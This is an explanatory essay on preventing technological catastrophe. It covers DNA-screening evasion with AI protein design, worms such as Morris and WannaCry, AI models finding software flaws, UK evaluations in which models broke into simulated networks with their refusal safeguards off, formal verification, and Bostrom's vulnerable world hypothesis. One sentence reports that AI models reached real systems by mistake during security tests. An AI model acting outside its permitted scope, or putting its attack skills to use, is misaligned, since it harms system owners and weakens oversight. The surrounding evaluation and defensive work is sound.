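Screening also depends on a list of dangers, which can include only those that someone has already recognised. When scientists discover a new one, adding it to a public list reveals it to attackers. Esvelt proposes that scientists report it privately to the people who run the database, who would add it in encrypted form among plausible decoys. Companies could then block the sequence without learning what it was. SecureDNA, a foundation that Esvelt co-founded, has built a free system of this kind, so he has an interest in the idea, though not obviously a financial one.

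### A weakness found and repaired

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft began to examine whether AI tools for designing proteins could be used to get around DNA screening. Such tools can generate proteins that work like natural ones but have different sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues designed altered versions of hazardous proteins on a computer, without making any, and found that screening software missed many of them.

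Before publishing, the team alerted the makers of the screening software and spent about ten months working with them on a repair. The paper came out in *Science* in October 2025, after suppliers had begun using the improved software. It reported that the repaired programs caught about 97 percent of the altered sequences most likely to still work. The team withheld the most sensitive data and code, and an independent biosecurity organisation now decides which researchers may see them.

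The preventive system had failed in a way its designers had not foreseen, and a rapid response repaired it before any known harm. The response window was the time until somebody with worse intentions found the same weakness. Nobody could measure that time, but secrecy probably lengthened it. Easy copying had defeated export controls on encryption, but here it helped the defenders by letting the repair spread in a way that no vaccine can.

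Conditions were favourable because friendly researchers found the flaw first and only a few software makers had to cooperate. The repair did nothing about suppliers that don't screen at all, and it left about 3 percent of the most worrying sequences undetected. The team used computer predictions to judge which sequences would work, so laboratory tests could raise or lower that figure. Protein-design tools keep improving, so the people who maintain the screening software will have to keep looking for new weaknesses.

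## Computer security from the Morris worm to AI that finds software flaws

The makers of DNA-screening software had not foreseen the flaw that Microsoft's researchers found, but it would have surprised few people in computer security. Security specialists assume that every large program contains mistakes its programmers don't know about, and that somebody will eventually use one to break in.

### Why authors don't know what their programs can do

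A programmer can read every line of a program and still not know everything it will do, because the lines interact in too many ways to check. A program with 40 independent on-off settings can run in about a trillion combinations. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take 35 years. Large programs have far more settings, and they depend on what users type and on other people's programs. The software-checking company Runtime Verification argues in *AI is making software harder to secure* that audits miss flaws that arise between components, when one relies on an unwritten assumption about another.

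There is also a theoretical limit to checking software. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether every program will finish running, and later work extended this to almost any question about what programs do. Experts can still prove that a particular program is free of a particular fault, so software is not always deeply opaque in Müller's strict sense. But for decades hardly anyone could afford such proofs. In 1985 the US Department of Defense published security grades for computer systems, and the highest grade required a mathematical check of the design. Very few products earned it, because the work took years and most customers wanted newer, cheaper machines.

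Attackers also have an advantage, because they may need only one flaw. Suppose a program starts with 200 serious flaws and its makers have a 99 percent chance of finding each one before release. The chance that at least one remains is

*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.*

Security engineers therefore plan for break-ins. They keep backups, divide networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest, and record activity so that someone can notice when something is wrong. These measures help no matter which flaw the intruder used.

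### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself onto machines it had already reached, and the copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. Although Morris had written the whole program himself, he did not foresee what it would do on thousands of computers at once.

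The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, but this is little more than a guess based on the share infected at one university. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer turned security investigator, surveyed the network and found that about 2,000 machines were infected within 15 hours.

Programmers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed the worm overnight, and in less than 12 hours the Berkeley group had worked out initial steps for stopping it. Distributing those steps was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and so could not receive the instructions. A friend of Morris sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the disrupted network delayed it by a day or more. Most sites recovered within a few days. The delay did little lasting harm because the worm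 destroyed no files.

Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency was funding the first computer emergency response team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its staff took reports of attacks, analyzed them, warned other sites and told software makers about flaws, but they could not order anyone to act on a warning. Separate teams communicated badly during a second worm in 1989, so in 1990 several of them formed an international forum, which now has hundreds of members.

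### WannaCry and the computers nobody had repaired

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and displayed a demand for payment. It disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, and officials later estimated that the health service had cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

The US National Security Agency discovered the flaw that WannaCry used and kept it secret for spying, until somebody obtained and published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. The English health service's digital agency told hospitals in March and April to install it. Most of the infected computers worldwide ran Windows 7, which the patch covered.

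Some of the delay was understandable. A hospital scanner may run for many years on the software it came with, an update can break another program that doctors rely on, and staff cannot restart a ward's computers whenever they want. But many organisations had simply neglected to install updates.

By the terms of the response-time condition, detection was complete and a remedy existed before WannaCry had a single victim. Only deployment failed. Partial deployment also does less than one might expect against something that spreads. Suppose that each week the owners of a fifth of the unpatched computers install the patch. After 59 days about 15 percent remain vulnerable. As with a virus, the outbreak shrinks only if

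*R × share still vulnerable < 1,*

where *R* is the number of machines that each infected one would reach if nobody had installed the patch. If *R* is 50, each infected machine still infects seven or eight others, and owners would have to patch more than 98 percent of computers to stop the worm.

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, stopped most of the spread by luck about seven hours after the outbreak began. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he bought the address for about $11, as he often did with such addresses to track infections. He did not know when he bought it that each copy of the worm would stop if the address answered.

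The kill switch worked so fast because every copy of the worm checked the same address, a weakness the attackers had built in by accident. This let one person act for every computer owner. But Hutchins could not unlock files that the worm had already locked or protect computers that could not reach the address, and versions without the check appeared within days. He gave owners more time to install the patch, but many still didn't. On 27 June another attack, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

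Responders cannot count on attackers making such a mistake. But Hutchins found the address because his job was to watch new malicious software, much as the British Antarctic Survey found the ozone hole because it had kept measuring ozone.

### Flaw-finding tools that anyone could use

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the security field dealt with worms without restricting access to computers or the internet. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested more and distributed patches better. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize tools that find flaws automatically. One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see which ones make it crash. These tools have long searched at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them.

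The history mostly supports them. Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin began fuzzing in 1988 and found that random input could crash or freeze roughly a quarter to a third of the standard programs they tried. In 1995 Dan Farmer and another researcher released SATAN, a free program that checked networks for known weaknesses. Farmer lost his job over it, and press reports predicted a wave of break-ins that never came. Since 2016 Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 2023 the service had helped programmers fix more than 10,000 security flaws.

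Kapoor and Narayanan write that this was possible because defenders had the same tools as attackers and deeper access to the systems they were testing, and because organisations interested in defence paid for much of the work. Two other conditions probably mattered. The tools mostly found faults, and turning a fault into a working attack usually took a skilled person. Programmers could also more or less keep up with the faults the tools found.

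The change was still painful. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers were far ahead for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government intervention could plausibly have reduced the harm. There is no way to test whether restricting tools in the 1990s would have made things better or worse.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

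In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). Under the older practice, defenders could have downloaded it, but Anthropic shared it only with selected defenders through Project Glasswing, whose first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

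*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, although nobody had designed it for security work. One flaw it found, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines over the network. Anthropic discovered these abilities by testing the model, and so had a chance to act before anyone else could use it.

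By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which rated 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

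Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source projects, who had patched 75. The company expected more patches soon, because software makers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. It had also probably missed some unannounced patches. But it acknowledged a shortage of people to make the repairs. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster, using a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

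Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for powerful models and careful releases. Its report of slow repairs is probably the most reliable part of its account, because it is the least flattering. WannaCry also exploited slow repairs, but in 2017 the patch existed and many owners had not installed it, whereas in 2026 many flaws had no patch yet. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* accordingly announced that the company would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repaired software into use.

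The head start was short. Within weeks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as skilled at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI measured the lag of models that anyone can download at four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this did not predict how soon those models would catch up with the newest jump in skill.

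OpenAI also gave defenders a model that the public could not use, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In tests, it responded to 95 percent of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders had the same tools as attackers under the older practice, but these companies were trying to give them better ones, if only temporarily.

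### A test network with no planted way in

AISI measures how well models carry out cyberattacks by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these attacks, which takes 32 steps on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported at the time that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

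The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with a security firm. It had stronger controls and, unlike the earlier one, no weakness that the builders had planted for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

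| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make them refuse such work in public use. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A real company might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. The result is therefore good evidence of how well the models find a way in, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could avoid being caught.

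Results were more mixed in a test on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the company's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer. AISI tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models improved faster still. A defence plan based on the first estimate would have been out of date within months.

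### What attackers did with AI

For most of 2026, defenders seemed to be ahead. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and by September there had been no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In one month, programmers patched more than a thousand flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

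On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how criminals had combined cheap AI models with freely available programs designed for testing an organisation's own defences. None of the weaknesses they used were new, but the programs worked faster and more thoroughly than people. They could find a forgotten password or key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

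This is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because the criminals were using the kind of open defensive tool it favours. But the NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks, which supports their view that the money should go into defence. It added that the programs are noisy and so easy to detect, though later ones may not be. Both findings fit a division that Kapoor and Narayanan expect. A browser maker with a large security team can use AI to find and repair hundreds of flaws, while a school or small hospital mostly faces faster attackers.

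David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Attackers can let an AI program try things and fail, but defenders cannot yet trust one to make changes on its own to systems that people depend on. Models from several companies had also reached real systems by mistake during security tests that summer, which is unlikely to have increased that trust.

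After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In 2017 many hospitals had still not installed a patch after 59 days. Connecting fewer systems is easier and requires no knowledge of the flaw, because an attacker on the internet cannot directly reach a machine that is not connected to it.

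### Proofs instead of patches

A patch removes one flaw after somebody has found it, while formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws by proving mathematically that a program cannot fail in a specified way. A small program then checks every step of the proof. The method is decades old but laborious. Verifying seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years.

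In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs as a defence against AI that can now easily find and exploit bugs.

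Claude started from existing fuzz tests and turned each into a statement to prove. A fuzz test runs a program on many inputs and looks for a crash, while the proof establishes that no input below a certain size can cause one. That size is 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An input of that length contains about half a billion bits, so a fuzzer could only ever try a tiny fraction of the roughly 2 to the power of half a billion possible inputs. While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

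The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), far more than anyone will read. Nobody needs to read them because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI model has to try again. The checker is short enough for people to verify separately. Kleppmann expected cheaper proofs to make it affordable to verify much more software, and the project is good evidence that this has begun.

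Proofs that took little work to produce would change the balance between prevention and response in this field, because engineers turned to detection and patching largely because prevention took too much work. Proofs also suit an opaque technology because nobody has to imagine the attack. If a proof shows that no input can make a program misuse its memory, any attack that relies on such misuse will fail, even one nobody has thought of yet.

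But a proof holds only for a particular model of the machine and a particular description of correct behaviour, as *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) stresses. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with writing those descriptions, but the point is sound. The calculation for Bravo had the same weakness, because it left out a reaction. Claude's proofs cover 239 specific ways of running the libraries, on a simplified model of Linux and of a type of chip called RISC-V. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that on 30 October the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first such proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux.

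A program can also be free of crashes and still let in anyone who has the password. Claude's proofs do not address weaknesses such as the forgotten keys that the NCSC warned about in November. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also warns that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists. A hospital that takes months to install a patch will probably take at least as long to replace a library that seems to work.

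## Bostrom's proposal for preventive policing, and its critics

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody invented a weapon as easy to copy as a computer worm and as destructive as a nuclear bomb. Worms rarely kill people and few organisations can make nuclear bombs, but this weapon would let anyone kill millions. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that ends humanity. The later paper takes the case for prevention much further by working out what powers governments would need to stop anyone from using such a weapon.

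### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. A ball can't be put back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one more through luck than through wise policy.

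Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nuclear bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that they needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

In this version of history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists will soon have the same idea. Few will stop publishing if he asks without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. If he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories, the government cannot explain the ban in public, so dismissed physicists and students wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently.

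Bostrom imagines a world in which people can easily make nuclear bombs from materials such as glass and batteries. After bombs destroyed a few cities, governments might be willing to seize batteries and ban glassmaking, but pieces of old glass would still be everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live with informers and police raids. In the pessimistic scenario, rival groups fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Before physicists understood fission, they could not have known whether nuclear bombs would be hard or easy to make.

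### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to make a serious crime virtually impossible. No authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

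The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing under these conditions, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, and leaves open whether it is true.

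Bostrom finds most remedies inadequate. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Banning selected research can delay a dangerous discovery, but secrets leak and other people make the same discovery independently. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are in every household. Threats of punishment do not deter someone who is willing to die.

Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or 10,000 to devastate civilisation, and that each tenfold step in between is equally likely to contain the true number. That range covers four tenfold steps. Halving the number of potential attackers moves only about 0.3 of a step, since 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2, and so reduces the risk by

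*0.3 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.5 percentage points.*

Bostrom, reasoning in the same way, puts the benefit at 5 to 10 percent.

That leaves two remedies. One is preventive policing so effective that no individual or small group could carry out a highly illegal act. The other is global governance strong enough to stop governments from starting a catastrophic war, or from tolerating dangers within their borders that threaten everyone else. Policing mainly addresses weapons like the easy bomb. It would do little about a technology that gave governments a reason to strike first, or about a hidden danger like the one physicists feared in 1945.

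### Everyone under watch

To illustrate how far such policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send pictures and sound to a computer, where AI examines the wearer's movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the AI alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how governments could use such a system.

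Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. The $140 figure is a price at which the system would look affordable, not an estimate of its cost in 2019.

The computing, at least, has become cheaper. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimates that AI could examine one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for $30 billion a year, or about $300 per camera. Examining one frame a second would cost about $3,000 per camera, but Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year, which would bring it to $30 after two years. Tags, networks and officers would cost extra. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, points out that AI can also now answer questions in ordinary language about what a video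 shows.

Bostrom's most uncomfortable claim is that, in some scenarios, a reliable surveillance system would have to exist before anybody invented the weapon it was meant to stop. A scientist might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days or hours to respond, but building the system would take years. They could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off until someone invented such a weapon.

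Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason for governments to build a system of preventive policing, but he does not conclude that they should. He says almost nothing about the reasons against it because he thinks people already know them well. The paper therefore supports only the claim that if the world is vulnerable in this way, ordinary policing will not be enough.

### What stopping 99 percent would achieve

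Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 such people. If the police intercepted 99 percent of them, 80 would remain.

Suppose each of 8,000 attackers could destroy a city district and kill 10,000 people. Intercepting all but 80 of them would reduce the deaths from 80 million to 800,000, a terrible loss, but one civilisation could survive. If each attacker could kill a million people, 8,000 attacks could destroy civilisation, while 80 would kill 80 million people, still well below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's population. But if a single attacker could end civilisation, reducing the number from 8,000 to 80 would not make it any safer.

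For such a weapon, even 99.99 percent would be inadequate. An average of 0.8 attackers would get through, and if the police had the same independent chance of catching each one, the chance of at least one success would be

*1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55 percent.*

To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the police could miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000. Because new attackers would keep appearing, the police would have to maintain that record indefinitely. Bostrom's system is more convincing against a weapon that destroys cities than against the world-ending weapons that would seem to justify it most.

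How much work a weapon takes to build also matters. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive its invention. If the same five people could instead release a germ that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years without stronger policing.

### A system that a tyrant could inherit

Bostrom admits that a government that can stop every terrorist can also stop every rebellion. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, its rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when a worse government took office.

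Torr, Morse and Trager (2025) argue in *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* that citywide face recognition and automated censorship already strengthen authoritarian power. Patel thinks American law already permits a great deal of surveillance, which has been limited mainly by a shortage of people to look at the data. As AI removes that limit, Patel expects the remaining protection to be a political norm against using AI for surveillance.

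Surveillance might create more attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković fears that oppressive policing will radicalise people, whose attacks will then justify more policing. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens. If the police intercepted 99 percent of attackers, oppression would have to multiply the number of attackers a hundredfold to cancel the benefit, but if they intercepted only 50 percent, doubling the number would be enough.

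Bostrom replies that engineers could divide control of the system, so that several independent bodies had to approve each use and officials saw only the information they needed. He also suggests that building a careful system in calm times might keep a government from building a worse one in a panic. That is possible, but the people who built the careful system would not choose who ran it later.

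The choice depends on two risks, devastation and tyranny, both of which could be irreversible. Suppose civilisation has a 10 percent chance of facing devastation, surveillance would halve that chance, and permanent tyranny would be equally bad. Surveillance would then reduce the risk of devastation by 5 percentage points, so it would make the world safer only if it added less than 5 points to the risk of permanent tyranny. Bostrom estimates neither probability, and Steel's rule that a precaution should be judged by the same standard as the danger would require considering both.

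### Innocent people under suspicion

Plotters would be so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. If it caught 99 percent of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 each year, it would flag 7,920 plotters and eight million innocent people, or about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter.

Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. To reach even that ratio, the system could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. Governments would still imprison about 800,000 innocent people.

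Most alarms need not lead to prison. An officer could ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. Bostrom also suggests showing an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and sending it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it needed investigation. Such checks would protect innocent people, but each one gives a real plotter another chance to look harmless, so a system that must catch almost every plotter can use few of them.

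### Whether destruction is getting easier

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous. He had seen warnings about guns, germs, computer hacking and other threats, but no data series showing such a trend for any of them. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. Sandberg also looked for a trend and found no strong one. By a standard index of lethality, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon do about equal harm per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

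In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives reasons to think that past trends are a poor guide. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted in the 1940s that the atomic bomb would never go off. To someone who knew nothing about nuclear reactions, it would seem absurd that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

Nielsen also imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames, but magnesium can burn in it. Once chemists there learned to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, one of them might set fire to the whole surface. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the example shows how a danger could stay hidden until science advanced far enough to reveal it.

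In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen goes further than Bostrom and says he thinks people will probably one day discover cheap, simple "recipes for ruin". He admits this is partly an intuition, and that physicists and chemists may share it more readily than economists because they have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects.

The data Hanson asks for would be a good test of the claim that destruction is steadily getting easier, but a weaker test of Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one exceptional discovery. Still, a hypothesis is a poor basis for deciding how much freedom to give up if no number of peaceful years can count as evidence against it. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". There is little evidence for weighing an unlikely disaster, which can justify more government power, against an equally unlikely tyranny, which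 can justify less.

### Dangers without a culprit

Some disasters would have no attacker to intercept. Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that useful technologies could accumulate until civilisation depended on so many connected systems that one failure brought down the rest. If a system needs all its parts, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the whole system has about a 3 percent chance of failing that year with three parts and about 39 percent with 50. A farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals may now need satellites, imported chips and remote servers.

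Hidden connections make this harder to manage. Carmakers had tried to spread their risk among several paint suppliers, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they learned that those suppliers all bought a metallic pigment from one factory. Companies also have too little reason to prepare, because a firm that fails loses only its own business, while its failure may harm everyone who depends on it.

Manheim argues that this would end in collapse only if people could not return to simpler systems, failures were rare enough for complexity to build up, and one failure triggered others or shared a cause with them. He finds each condition plausible but has not shown that all of them will hold. Computer networks, which engineers designed to survive faults, are an encouraging exception. He favors funding more research on resilience. Preventive policing would not reduce the danger of collapse, and a worldwide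 surveillance system that everyone's safety relied on might add to it.

### Recognising a weapon nobody has imagined

Bostrom's system depends on recognising suspicious behaviour, but nobody can describe that behaviour in advance for a deeply opaque technology. An officer who saw someone put a battery beside a sheet of glass would have no reason to worry unless he already knew about the easy bomb.

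His scenario partly avoids this problem by assuming that news of the discovery spreads before the first attack. Officials could then tell the system within hours what to look for. Against an unforeseen weapon, the cameras would therefore be part of a rapid response, installed before anyone knew what they would need to detect. If the inventor told nobody and one use could end civilisation, officials would have no time to learn what to look for.

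The system could instead look for anything unusual. Esvelt's plan for monitoring sewage does something similar, but a new virus can be detected because it multiplies. Someone plotting harm produces no such signal, and inventors, artists and hobbyists do unusual things all the time. Officials who wanted fewer false alarms might start discouraging harmless eccentricity.

Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies before anyone builds them, to find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He argues that a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part, by understanding how the main groups of parts work together. But a mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed. Ćirković answers that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible, which is true but does not show that this map is possible. A good map would also show attackers where to look, and Bostrom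 notes that assessing a risk can increase it in this way.

### Building the protection first

Governments and funders can also slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because it changes the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which people could have discovered before they began crossing oceans. If they had, vaccines could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

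A protective technology may make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it or replace it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that needed a code. The military resented them, installation lagged for years, and officers may have set the codes to zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features work poorly when engineers add them late. Replacing a technology can also take decades, but steady support helps. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number sold has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90 percent.

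A protective project needs less agreement than a ban, because it needs only one willing funder, while a ban can fail if one country or laboratory ignores it. If 20 funders each have an independent 10 percent chance of supporting a project, the chance that at least one will is about 88 percent. The market may still provide too little protection, because many people benefit from it without paying. Nielsen suggests taxing companies for the harm their technologies do to others.

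Someone must also judge which technologies are protective. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to design stealth bombers. Sandberg accepts that such judgements are often unreliable, especially for technologies with many uses, but thinks they are easier when the effect is direct, as with encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Quantum computers are a known threat, but Esvelt's respirators and clean air would also protect people from an unforeseen germ. Neither kind of protection helps against a weapon for which no defence is possible, and Bostrom expects differential development only to gain time in such cases.

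### Surveillance that limits the watchers

Nielsen calls Bostrom's proposal extreme and suspects there are alternatives, but he also asks whether engineers could design surveillance that protects freedom. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as the ones people have now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, backed by mathematics where possible and by practical safeguards elsewhere.

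Nielsen is encouraged by how little anyone has tried to design better surveillance systems. Most have had weak outside oversight and no competition, and their designers served the organisation doing the watching. The messaging app Signal, by contrast, suggests what engineers can do when they put users first. Nielsen is also surprised that Apple, which knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens, has done so little harm with the information. That may be due more to the laws and politics where Apple operates than to its technology.

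Dividing control among several people could protect against abuse. If five independent officials had to approve each search, and each had a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive one, all five would do so only once in 100,000 attempts. But if one ruler appointed all five, the chance could be close to 10 percent or much higher, so technical limits depend on political limits. Nielsen has not yet offered a design. Even if a system were perfectly honest, the people running it would still need to know which threats to look for.

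Bostrom would begin with much narrower measures. He suggests background checks for people in certain biology laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy the machines. These steps would not require watching everyone, but he warns that they would not stop a black ball from another field and might protect people only for a time.

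## Advanced AI: restrict access, or use the delay to adapt

Bostrom feared a discovery that would let almost anyone kill millions. Some researchers think advanced AI could have a similar effect by giving untrained people the skills of an expert hacker or virologist. They disagree about whether governments should stop such models from spreading or prepare for a time when everyone has them.

### Abilities found by testing

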